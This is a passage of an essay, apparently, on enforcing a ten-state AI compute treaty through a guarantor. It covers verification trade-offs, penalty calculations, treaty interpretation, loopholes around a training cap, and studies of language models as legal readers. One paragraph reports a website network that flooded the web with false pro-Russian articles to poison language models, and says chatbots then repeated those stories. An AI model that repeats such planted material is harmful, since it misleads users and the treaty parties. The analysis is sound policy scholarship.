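Better AI both helps and hinders inspection, because a system that can spot a forbidden run in a stream of data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from the same data. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems might extract from the records. So it hands over less, which makes its rival less certain that it is complying and leads the rival to demand more access.

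A guarantor might break this circle by seeing everything and announcing only whether a state had complied. Baker and colleagues suggest that automated tests could give only a yes or no for the same reason. But if the guarantor announces only "no", the other nine states have no evidence to check before they accept a punishment, and the guarantor would hold the military secrets of all ten. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, and they admit that other states might think this unfair.

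The negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests ran into the same difficulty. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, and a visit was also an opportunity to spy. By early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

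Daley argues that both numbers came from each government's judgment of how much uncertainty it could accept, not from seismic expertise. Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose that 20 suspicious tremors occur in a year, one of them is a bomb, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections would find the bomb 15 per cent of the time, and seven would find it 35 per cent of the time. A guarantor could have calculated both figures, but it could not have told the two governments which chance of detection was high enough.

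The ten states' treaty has the same gap, since it promises inspectors access without saying how often. Parties can specify this. Scher and colleagues, for example, would allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But every member of a council that starts with only the United States and China must approve each inspection, so either country could block an inspection of itself. An independent guarantor would remove that veto, which is a good reason to want one but also why a great power might refuse.

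### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty just above one point was enough in the payoff table, but a real guarantor would miss some breaches and punish some honest states. Let *d* be the probability that it punishes a state that cheated, and *f* the probability that it punishes one that did not. Let *F* be the penalty and *g* the gain from cheating.

A state that cheats can expect *g* − *dF*. A state that complies can expect −*fF*, because it will sometimes suffer the penalty for nothing. Complying is at least as good if −*fF* ≥ *g* − *dF*, which rearranges to:

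(*d* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g*

With *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 and the table's gain of 1, the penalty must be at least 1 ÷ (0.8 − 0.05), or about 1.33. False alarms weaken the threat because they make honesty less rewarding. If the guarantor punished honest states as often as cheats, no penalty would deter cheating.

If cheating gains 1,000 points instead of 1, the penalty must be at least 1,333, and an honest state then expects to lose about 67 points to mistaken punishment. In the original table, the treaty was worth only 2 points to each state. It would be worth more if a race could end in conquest, but any state facing a loss that large would want the guarantor to require stronger evidence before punishing.

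Demanding stronger evidence lowers both *d* and *f*. The table compares two invented standards of proof, each with the smallest penalty that deters cheating.

| | Lower standard (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05) | Higher standard (*d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty needed if *g* = 1 | 1.33 | 2.04 |
| Honest state's expected loss | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Penalty needed if *g* = 1,000 | 1,333 | 2,041 |
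| Honest state's expected loss | 67 | 20 |

The higher standard leads to fewer wrongful punishments of honest states, but it deters cheating only with a heavier penalty. If *g* is 1 and the parties allow no penalty above 1.5, the higher standard no longer deters cheating, while the lower one still does. The parties therefore have to choose between more wrongful punishments and penalties so heavy that they may not be willing to have them imposed.

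### When punishment comes too late

These calculations also assume that the guarantor can always collect. A state that had used a forbidden model to make itself dominant might refuse to pay. If *c* is the chance that the guarantor can still punish a state after a successful breach, the condition becomes (*cd* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g*.

If *c* is 5 per cent, *cd* is 0.04, below the false-alarm rate of 0.05. The left-hand side is then negative, and raising the penalty makes cheating *more* attractive, because honest states stay within the guarantor's reach and are sometimes punished by mistake, while successful cheats usually escape.

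Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar point about rival states in *The Manhattan Trap*: if superintelligence would be militarily decisive, rivals have to act before it exists. They also argue that a race is so dangerous, even to the winner, that well-informed states would prefer mutual restraint. In that case *g* is negative, and states need only reassurance that the others are holding back. This would make the guarantor's job much easier, but a government that thinks it can control a superintelligence will still see a large gain in building one first.

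The guarantor therefore has to stop the breach itself, and its speed matters as much as its ability to detect breaches. Suppose a forbidden run takes four months and inspectors have a one-in-three chance of discovering it each month, which gives them an 80 per cent chance overall. If it takes two months to confirm the finding and stop the run, only discoveries in the first two months come early enough, and the chance of stopping it falls to 56 per cent. A state hoping to gain 1,000 points could still expect about 440 before any penalty. To reduce that to the one point in the original table, the guarantor would have to stop 999 attempts out of 1,000.

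Daley writes that discovering a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". But under the ten states' treaty, a run is legal until it passes the cap of 10²⁸ operations. Chips that block operations could stop a run exactly at the cap. Where chips can't do this, a guarantor that wants to intervene early has to act against a state that has not yet exceeded the cap, based on a large chip purchase or an unexplained building.

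The parties can deal with this by making the preparations illegal too. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer must report any run above 10²² operations before it starts, hand over the code and data for review, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Officials can also pause an approved run if the model shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. The reporting rule lets inspectors establish a breach without guessing the developer's intentions, but it also requires them to supervise a great deal of harmless work. The pausing rule still requires someone to judge what is worrisome.

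### What the parties can settle in advance

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention sets international law's default rule for serious breaches. A breach is "material" if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A run above the cap would surely qualify, but a benefit payment a week late would not.

If one of the ten states commits a material breach, the other nine can unanimously suspend or end the treaty. A state that the breach particularly affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, and lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. Except in cases of special urgency, a state must first give three months' notice, which is long enough to finish most of a four-month training run.

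Article 60 releases the victims of a breach from their promises but does not make the offender keep its own. If one large state broke the cap, the other could lawfully start racing, which is the outcome the guarantor is supposed to prevent. The treaty's own rules on breaches take precedence over Article 60, so the ten states could write a different rule. They might agree, for example, that everyone else stays under the cap while the guarantor deals with the offender.

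They could also specify a standard of proof. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges against a state. An enforcer that has to act early cannot wait for evidence that strong. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues allow sabotage, seizure of chips and even military strikes on "credible evidence". Under their draft, anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without permission is also presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

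A numerical standard, such as 95 per cent certainty, would be more precise but would still require some judgment. If one state in fifty cheats in a given year, about three in four positive results from a test with *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 will be false. How sure the guarantor should be after a positive result therefore depends on how likely the state was to cheat in the first place. The parties could tell the guarantor to assume the same initial likelihood for every state, which would be even-handed but would make it ignore what it knew about a particular government. If they let the guarantor set the figure, it would have to decide how far to trust each of them.

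Penalties are easier to specify. The parties could agree, for example, that a state forfeits twice the computing power it used illegally, for a year. Scher and colleagues list extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions, but leave the choice among them to the council. Under the customary rules on countermeasures, an injured state's response must be commensurate with its injury, but deterrence requires a penalty that grows with the gain from cheating and the difficulty of catching it. These principles can conflict, because a run that the guarantor stops halfway may have injured nobody. The parties can choose which principle to follow for the breaches they foresee, but the guarantor will have to choose for unforeseen breaches unless the parties forbid it to punish those.

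The parties also have to decide who is liable for a breach. A developer might break the cap without its government's knowledge, and a fine on the state would then fall on taxpayers who didn't know either. Yet if only the developer were liable, a government could encourage a breach and let the company take the blame. The treaty could hold the state responsible whatever it knew, or require the guarantor to find out who gave the order. Scher and colleagues also want each country to punish individual researchers who do forbidden work. This penalizes the people who choose to do the work, but it works only if the country is willing to punish scientists it may have secretly employed.

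Harm to bystanders is the hardest of these matters to write rules for. Cutting power to a data centre to stop a forbidden run might also shut down a hospital's computers. If the large states shared the benefits of AI by running services for the eight smaller ones, switching off a large state's data centres would punish the smaller states too. The parties could list sites that the guarantor must never touch, but those sites would then be an obvious place to hide forbidden runs.

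Scher and colleagues instead tell states to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and have the council review each action. Whoever applies that clause has to make a policy judgment about how much harm to accept for a given reduction in danger. If the guarantor has to act within hours, it will make that judgment itself.

The ten states could limit such judgments by treating reversible measures differently from irreversible ones. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting more closely first and, in extreme cases, switching off the suspect data centres during the investigation. The guarantor might be allowed to impose such a shutdown for a fixed number of days, while destroying hardware would need a vote of the states other than the accused. Those states might not agree before the shutdown ended, so the treaty could specify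 whether the data centres would then restart or stay off. All the parties would choose this default when they signed, before they knew which state would be accused.

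## Reading the terms and filling the gaps

The ten states can write a default for a suspect data centre because they can foresee that situation. Other disputes will involve situations that nobody foresaw at the signing, or that the negotiators foresaw but could not agree on. An agreement with such gaps is incomplete, and whoever decides what it requires in those cases writes the missing terms.

### Why agreements have gaps

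Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the standard economic account of incomplete agreements from the mid-1980s onwards. Agreements have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, and negotiating over unlikely events is not worth the effort. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, and a complete contract would need an agreed answer for every combination that mattered. Some facts are also clear to both parties but impossible to prove to a court, which therefore cannot enforce terms that depend on them.

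These economists studied who gets to decide what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation. Suppose a power company buys coal at a fixed price from the mine next to its plant, and then a new pollution law means that it needs coal from a different seam, which the contract doesn't mention. If someone else owns the mine, the owner can refuse to dig until the company pays nearly everything the coal is worth to it. If the company owns the mine, it can order the digging itself. Grossman and Hart called this power the residual right of control, and they treated it as the essence of ownership. A company that expects the mine's owner to demand such a high price will also invest less at the start, so a gap in the contract can do harm before any dispute arises.

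Like the mine owner, each government today decides what happens in its own data centres on any matter a treaty doesn't cover. A guarantor that filled those gaps itself would take that right from every government.

A superintelligent guarantor might at least help the parties leave fewer gaps in their agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that AI agents can work through very long texts, so states could write separate obligations for individual military bases or undersea cables, and rules that apply only if a particular technology appears. But clauses are more likely to conflict in a longer text, and governments that are short of time or goodwill may not agree on the details.

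Even with more foresight, a problem would remain that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of general rules. It arises partly because rule-makers do not know what cases will come up, and partly because they have not fully settled their aims. The people who banned vehicles wanted quiet, but they never had to decide how much quiet they would give up for the children's fun. Somebody has to make that choice when the toy car arrives, and Hart thought that a judge who did so was making law, because there was no earlier decision to discover.

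Ronald Dworkin disagreed, and his view is more promising for the proposal. He argued that even hard cases usually have a right answer, and he imagined a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, who could find it. A superintelligent guarantor would be much like Hercules. But Hercules chooses the reading that fits the legal record and gives it the best moral justification. A guarantor that did the same would need a theory of political morality, and two rival governments would want to know whose theory it was using.

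### Three ways to train past the cap

The treaty's cap of 10²⁸ operations is exact, but the term "training run" is not.

One difficulty is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁷ operations training a teacher, 2 × 10²⁷ having it write practice material, and 2 × 10²⁷ training the student. Each step is under the cap, but the total, 1.3 × 10²⁸, is over it. Chips that carry the count forward from inputs to outputs would catch this if the practice material came with a record of the operations behind it. Material from a teacher owned by a company in a state outside the agreement would have no such record. A rule that counted every teacher would also be hard to limit, because the web is full of text written by models,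 and new models are trained on it.

It is no easier to decide when linked training runs count as one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁷ operations and stops, and training later resumes from the saved copy. Everyone would call this one run if the developer had paused for a month to repair a power supply, but most people would call it two if another firm had bought the model and resumed training a year later for a different product. A developer can arrange a case anywhere between these. It could also train ten specialist models with 9 × 10²⁷ operations each and add a small program that sends every question to the right one. That system would have used nine times the cap in total, even though no models were merged.

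Some models keep learning while people use them. Suppose a company releases a model after 8 × 10²⁷ operations and updates it every night, using another 10²⁵ each time. The model reaches the cap after 200 nights if this all counts as one run, but the cap never applies if each night counts as a new run. The nightly figure is also uncertain. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, much of the computation goes into making the attempts, and that is the same kind of calculation as serving a customer. If the company saves a customer's session in March and trains on it in June, it is unclear whether the operations in March were training.

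Whether a party gains from a strict or a lenient reading depends on the question. The large states have the systems that learn in use, so the smaller states would like the terms on those systems read strictly. The large states gain from a strict reading on distillation, because distilling a large state's model is the cheapest way for a smaller state's developers to keep up. A guarantor that was always strict, or always lenient, would still be helping one group on one question and the other group on the next.

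The states could define all three cases now, since people already train models in these ways, but they cannot define a training method that someone invents after the agreement is signed.

### What the Vienna rules supply

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention set out international law's procedure for disputes of this kind. The general rule is to give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreements that the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements about what the treaty means, later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning, and other relevant rules of international law that bind them. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning prevails.

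Article 32 also lets an interpreter use the negotiating records and the circumstances of the signing to confirm a reading, or to settle one when the other materials leave the meaning obscure or lead to an absurd result.

These rules can settle many questions. If all ten states had spent three years reporting interrupted runs as single runs, their practice would settle the question about linked runs. The agreement's purpose might settle the question about distillation. If the preamble said the aim was to prevent models too capable to control, that would be a reason to count the teacher's training, since the student inherits the teacher's ability. If the aim was to stop any state from pulling far ahead, counting the teacher would work against it by shutting out the smaller states. But preambles tend to list every aim that any delegation asked for, so both aims may appear and leave the question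 open.

*Treaty-Following AI* sets out how agents might apply the rules. They would read the purpose clauses closely, so drafters should spell out the treaty's aims as well as its prohibitions. They would look up later agreements and statements in a database. If two readings were possible, they would prefer the one that let the treaty achieve its purpose. Finding the evidence would often be harder than reasoning about it, because the records of many negotiations are scattered or closed.

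A state might also plant false evidence, such as invented records of how other states had applied the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* cites 2025 studies of a similar effort, in which a network of websites published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence what language models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. Limiting the agents to an authenticated archive would help, but someone would have to control what goes into it.

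Even with perfect records, an agreement's terms may have several defensible readings. A government's lawyer looks for the one that suits the government, rather than the one a neutral judge would consider best. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states would be unlikely to deploy agents that ignored their interests altogether, so different states' agents might apply slightly different versions of the treaty. A single guarantor would avoid these differences, but the parties would have no second reading to compare with its own.

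States may also replace the default rules with their own. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests special definitions for technical terms, and a rule that agents should rely mainly on how other treaty-following agents have applied the treaty, so that their readings converge. That rule is sensible when there are many separate agents, but it would be circular with only one guarantor, because the guarantor's first ruling on distillation would become the main evidence for its second.

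The human tribunal that the agents consult on unclear points could also rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose. The agents could eventually extrapolate from its decisions.

### Language models as readers of law

How well machines can interpret legal texts is partly an empirical question, and the results so far are mixed. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes, wording the question in nine ways. The answer stayed the same under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute.

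Most of these models were small, and the strongest, GPT-4, was already old. One of the wordings also contained a double negative, which people find confusing too. GPT-4 was more consistent than the rest, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes. Still, a state that could choose the wording of its question to a model like this could often get the answer it wanted.

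The researchers also compared the models with people who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4's answers, after some statistical adjustment, predicted the majority view 83 per cent of the time, while always guessing that the policy applied would have been right 61 per cent of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor's cracked bathtub leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17 per cent of people did.

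Newer models have partly fixed this. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, gave fairly consistent answers under rewording, but those answers still matched people's poorly. So a guarantor might interpret "training run" consistently but differently from the signatories.

Treaties also contain standards, such as a duty to admit inspectors within a reasonable time, which require judgment to apply, unlike a numerical cap. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for figures in 25 legal settings, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. About half of the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest an ideal one. The models answered each question twenty times and gave only reasonable figures.

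The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less. The models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and they tended to favour governments and corporations. Nobody has tested whether this tendency would carry over to disputes between states, which the eight smaller states would want to know before signing.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise a deeper objection to all such tests. They argue that experiments cannot show whether a model's reading of a legal text is correct, because there is no answer key for legal meaning. They also argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

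In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well people and AI models can infer what the parties to a contract agreed. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, described a dispute that the clause would decide, and asked readers to choose the outcome it required from four options. In a contract between a talent agency and a promoter, for example, the hidden clause determined whether the agency kept its commission if the show did not take place. Over three contracts, lay readers were right 55 per cent of the time, practising lawyers and judges 59 per cent, and six leading models 88 per cent. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent.

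On another 119 contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, the models scored 87 per cent. This is strong evidence that a contract's text contains more information about its missing terms than lawyers had assumed, and that some apparent gaps are not gaps.

The models did worse when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Their answers were correct about 94 per cent of the time when the hidden clause followed the normal market or legal rule, and about 60 per cent when it reversed that rule. The first treaty of its kind has no market norm to follow, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

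All six models also missed the same five contracts. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly, the chance of all six missing even one contract in common would have been below one in a thousand. If each of the ten states brought its own model and they compared answers, they would therefore gain less assurance than they might expect.

Arbel and Hoffman's method answers the objection only where the parties had actually agreed on something. They say their case is weaker where the parties deliberately left a disagreement open. If the ten states never settled whether distillation counts, even a more capable model can't find what they agreed on, because they didn't agree.

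In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, while the judges did the opposite. Rewriting the instructions did not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges.

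In a 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another test, in which models made no mistakes in applying the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs a case, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Posner suggested that applying rules so exactly might be a weakness in a judge. It seems better suited to a guarantor, since the parties want their text applied whether or not the offender is likeable. But a new treaty has no precedents, so the guarantor would have none to follow in the first disputes.

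People could easily miss the point at which a model stops reading an agreement's terms and starts choosing what they mean. Coan and Surden (2025) connect the apparent neutrality of model-written legal analysis with the hope, dating back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of removing judges' subjectivity from law. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reply that using models to find ordinary meaning only highlights how many discretionary decisions the search involves. Someone still has to pick the model, word the question and decide what counts as ordinary.

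### Literal execution and The DAO

One way to keep the guarantor from making policy is to have it carry out the text exactly as written. An investment fund called The DAO tried this in 2016. It had no managers, only a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly keep a ledger and run programs. Investors paid in ether, the network's currency, and were supposed to vote on which projects to fund. They put in about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million. Under the fund's published terms, the code was the agreement, and no explanation in English could add to it or change it.

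An investor who disliked the fund's plans could leave with a share of the money. The code paid out the share before reducing the investor's balance. If an investor with a balance of 100 used a program that requested another payout as soon as the first arrived, the balance would still be 100, and the code would pay out a second 100, and then a third. On 17 June someone used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into a separate fund.

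Investors had meant for each of them to withdraw one share, once, but the code allowed more. In an anonymous letter, someone who said they were the attacker claimed the ether as a legitimate reward under the fund's own terms. The writer had a point, because the program had done exactly what its code permitted.

The code also kept the ether locked in the new fund for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. On 20 July most of the network adopted a change to the ledger that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. An informal vote had strongly favoured the change, though the holders of only about 5% of all ether took part. Opponents said that a promise to execute code was worthless if a majority could reverse results it disliked. They kept using the unaltered ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

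Ethereum's users could overrule the code because they controlled the computers that ran it. A guarantor strong enough to make great powers keep their agreements, and told to read the terms literally, would have completed the payment.

Literal reading also requires terms as definite as code, and "training run" is not that definite. The parties could add a rule that anything the treaty does not clearly forbid is allowed. This would settle many disputes without the guarantor making policy, and the parties would have chosen the rule themselves. But it would also make every loophole legal and give the advantage to whichever developer found it first. The guarantor would also still have to decide what counts as clearly forbidden.

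### Sending the question to someone else

The guarantor could instead ask the parties what they want whenever it finds a gap. If they agree, this is the best method, because their agreed reading counts as part of the treaty's meaning under Article 31.

If the states disagree about what a term means, the guarantor still has to act before they settle it. Suppose a large state's developer resumes an interrupted run and the ten states cannot agree whether it counts as a new one. Finishing the run is worth 10 points to the large state and would leave the other nine worse off by 14 points in total. If runs may continue during a dispute, the nine can pay the large state to stop, but it will want at least 10 points. If runs must pause, the nine pay nothing. The run stops in both cases, but the large state ends up at least 10 points better off under the first rule, at the expense of the other nine.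 Negotiations can also fail. If runs may continue and this one needs only four months, the large state can finish it by drawing out the talks for that long.

The rule that applies while a dispute is pending therefore gives someone the residual right of control. The states can choose this rule when they sign, rather than leaving the choice to the guarantor. For example, disputed runs could pause for 30 days and then continue unless seven states object. But the rule will tend to favour the same side repeatedly, because pausing runs helps whoever is behind and letting them continue helps whoever is ahead.

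The guarantor would also have to decide which questions are real gaps. A state that wanted to delay a rival could claim that the word "operation" is ambiguous. If the guarantor refers every such claim to the parties, states can use these claims to paralyse the treaty. If it dismisses weak claims, it needs a standard for judging them, and a strict standard would again have it settling open questions by itself.

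A human court would at least give an answer when the parties cannot. It would also fit the letter of the proposal, since the parties' appointees would make the choices and the guarantor would carry them out. For a related reason, Posner wants people to decide close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

The states' argument about whose values count would then become an argument about who appoints the judges. The ten states would have to agree on how many judges the two large states could name, and a state that disliked the results could stop the court from working. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking new appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear appeals. *Treaty-Following AI* also warns that a tribunal may drift so far from the parties' intentions that they leave the treaty.

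Courts are also slow, so the judges would need the power to order a pause within days, before hearing the full case. Their judgment, like the agreement, would then need interpreting. In 1962 the International Court of Justice ruled that the temple of Preah Vihear stood on Cambodian territory and that Thailand had to withdraw its forces from the temple and its "vicinity". The two countries disagreed about how far the vicinity extended, and their troops fought near the temple between 2008 and 2011. In 2013 the court explained what it had meant. A guarantor with orders to enforce the original judgment would have had to decide for itself where the vicinity ended, or wait 51 years for the court's explanation.

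### Asking the drafters' preserved minds

The most exotic option is to keep the drafters available forever. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, for millions of years. Such an institution could store emulations of human minds, or purpose-built AI minds, to give mostly unambiguous judgments about new situations. In a hard case, it would start fresh copies whose values had had no chance to change, and tell them only what they needed to know. It could brief several copies in different ways, let them discuss the case, and take a majority vote.

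Copies of a treaty's drafter could interpret it much faster than a court and would be much harder to corrupt gradually. Voting among the copies would remove random errors but not mistakes they all shared. A drafter from 2026 would also need to learn about a training method from 2040 before judging it, and whoever explained the method could shape the verdict. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests letting some copies advise on how to brief the others, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

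*AGI and Lock-in* also considers cases where the preserved minds give no clear answer. A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid exposing them to such cases and, in the extreme, could halt technological progress to prevent them. For the ten states, that would mean banning new training methods because the treaty's interpreters couldn't tell how to apply it to those methods. Such a ban would be one of the largest policy decisions anyone could make about AI.

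A modest version of the idea needs only an ordinary model, not human emulations, which are not available. Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties to a contract name the AI model whose predictions will help to fill its gaps. The ten states could freeze one model, test it on thousands of invented cases, and sign only when they could all accept its answers. They would then have approved many of its judgments in advance. But each state would also use its own AI to look for cases in which the frozen model's answer would favour it, and the states with the best AI would find the most such cases.

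Neither version helps with gaps that the negotiators left on purpose. Suppose the ten delegations argued over distillation, failed to agree, and left "training run" undefined so that they could sign. Their preserved copies would remember all of this and give the same conflicting answers. A majority vote would then let the eight smaller states impose a definition that the two large ones had refused to accept.

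## Which agreements the enforcer should accept

If the two large states were outvoted on the meaning of "training run", they could fairly object that they had never agreed to that meaning. A government can make the same objection to a whole treaty if it signed because an army stood at its border or because a rival had deceived it. The guarantor is instructed to enforce what the parties freely agree to, so it needs a validity rule that specifies which agreements it will enforce and which it will treat as void.

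Free consent may not be enough either, because the price-fixing companies mentioned earlier would both sign willingly, at their customers' expense.

### Signatures under pressure

Treaty law already has rules that make some agreements invalid. Under Article 51 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative. Article 52 voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. Article 53 voids a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that the world's states as a whole accept as having no exceptions. The bans on genocide and aggressive war are standard examples.

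Fraud and bribery have a milder effect than a breach of Article 52. If a rival tricks a state into signing a treaty, the state may disown the treaty or keep it. It loses the right to object if it learns the facts and carries on as before. Every clause of a treaty that breaches Article 52 is void from the start, whatever the victim does later.

For centuries, a treaty was valid even if one side had been coerced into signing it. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) recounts the reasoning of the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who thought that if losers could disown peace treaties, enemies would have to fight until one had destroyed the other. Lawyers turned against coerced treaties around the two world wars. The Munich Agreement of 1938, made under threat of war, gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia but did not stop it from taking more.

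Most lawyers take "force" in Article 52 to mean armed force, so the article covers less than its wording might suggest. At the conference that wrote the Convention, nineteen states proposed adding economic and political pressure to the article, but withdrew their amendment after Western states resisted. The conference adopted a separate, non-binding declaration condemning pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic" (United Nations, 1969).

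*Unequal Treaties Revisited* (Ding 2026) examines trade agreements that the United States announced with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. The agreements offered relief from American trade restrictions to countries that aligned with US tariffs on China. Cambodia promised not to challenge certain American tax measures at the World Trade Organization, and the United States promised almost nothing in return on that point. Ding finds that Article 52 does not cover this kind of pressure and that no recognised peremptory norm clearly does.

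Suppose the two large states had told the eight smaller ones to sign the compute treaty or lose their supply of AI chips. Nobody threatened military force, so a guarantor that applied Article 52 would enforce the treaty against the smaller states.

A state can also profit from a war between other states. In early 2025 the United States pressed Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth, and in March it suspended military aid and intelligence while Russian troops were attacking. Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025), written during the talks, argued that Article 52 might void such a deal even if "force" means only armed force. Article 52 does not specify who must use the force, so a treaty that one state extracts by exploiting another state's invasion might be covered. Some commentators reject that reading. According to TRT World Research Centre's *Coercion and Consequences*, the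 threat to its aid brought Ukraine back to the table, and it eventually signed. A guarantor would have had to choose a reading before enforcing the deal, and that choice would have decided who got the minerals.

### When one side is about to win

Coercion is harder to identify when nobody makes a threat. In the earlier example, two evenly matched states dispute something worth 100. Each will accept any share above 40, so neither can get more than 60 by bargaining. If one state's chance of winning a war rises to 80 per cent, its rival can expect only 10 from a war, after losses from fighting, and will accept any share above that. The stronger state can then ask for 89, and its rival will sign without any troops being moved, because both governments can calculate what the rival would get from a war.

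The prospect of force explains both these terms and the even split that two equal states would agree on, because each state compares every offer with what it would get by fighting. If the guarantor voided every treaty that the parties would not have signed without the prospect of war, it would void both agreements.

Rasmussen argues for a narrower test that requires a fairly direct link between the unlawful force and the treaty. In Rasmussen's example, an invader fights its victim to a stalemate, both sides withdraw, and much later they settle their border on fair terms. Under this test, the treaty is valid even though the war led to it. The test suits wars that are long over, but the danger from a coming lead in AI is still in the future. Power by itself is not an unlawful threat either. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that a state's readiness to use nuclear weapons as a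 deterrent can violate the Charter but does not necessarily do so.

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a more general test in a 1969 essay on coercion. A proposal is a threat if it makes the other side worse off than it would be in the normal course of events, and an offer if it makes the other side better off. He noted that "normal" could mean what we would expect to happen or what morality requires.

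Whether a treaty counts as an offer can depend on whether it is compared with what would happen without it or with what each side already has a right to. Suppose a state that expects to have superintelligence within a year promises to respect a neighbour's borders in return for control of the neighbour's data centres. If the neighbour would otherwise lose its independence, the treaty is a generous offer by the first comparison. By the second, if the neighbour has a right to its independence, the stronger state is demanding something in return for what it already owes. The enforcer cannot classify the treaty until someone chooses between these baselines, and that choice is a policy judgment.

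The lead may also be imaginary. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that AI may never give any state a decisive advantage, but that rivals might fear one anyway. A government might exaggerate its progress to get better terms, and someone would have to decide whether that was fraud or ordinary bluffing. A guarantor that already inspected both states' data centres could know about the exaggeration before they signed. Whether it told the weaker state or kept quiet would affect the bargain, so the rules would have to cover this too.

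International law settles disputes about coercion slowly. A state that claims coercion normally has to give three months' notice, as does a state responding to a breach. If another party objects and they cannot settle the matter within twelve months, the United Nations convention lets either ask for conciliation, which produces a non-binding report. Disputes about peremptory norms can go to the International Court of Justice. Lawyers disagree about whether states may ignore a coerced treaty in the meantime, and Rasmussen thinks they should usually wait for an authoritative ruling. If the guarantor also waited, it would have to either enforce the disputed terms or leave them unenforced for more than a year, and either choice would favour one side.

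Refusing to enforce coerced treaties could also prolong wars, as Burlamaqui feared. If an aggressor cannot keep its gains by treaty, it has less reason to stop fighting. It also has less reason to attack in the first place, and Rasmussen thinks this deterrent effect matters more. Of 24 peace agreements since 1945 that contained military or political commitments, Rasmussen found only four in which these commitments arguably favoured the aggressor. This is consistent with the rule working, but nuclear weapons and alliances may explain much of the pattern, and no international body has yet voided a peace agreement under Article 52.

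Others would leave more room for a settlement. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, there is little need to read Article 52 so restrictively. *Could VCLT 52 Block a Peace Treaty Entailing Territory Transfer* (2026) calls it a misinterpretation to treat the article as an absolute ban on transferring territory after a war.

### Threats that become believable

The enforcer could also create coercion that would not otherwise exist, because the ability to bind oneself can make threats believable as well as promises. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, explains why people want this ability. For example, the law gives companies a "right" to be sued, and without it nobody would lend them money.

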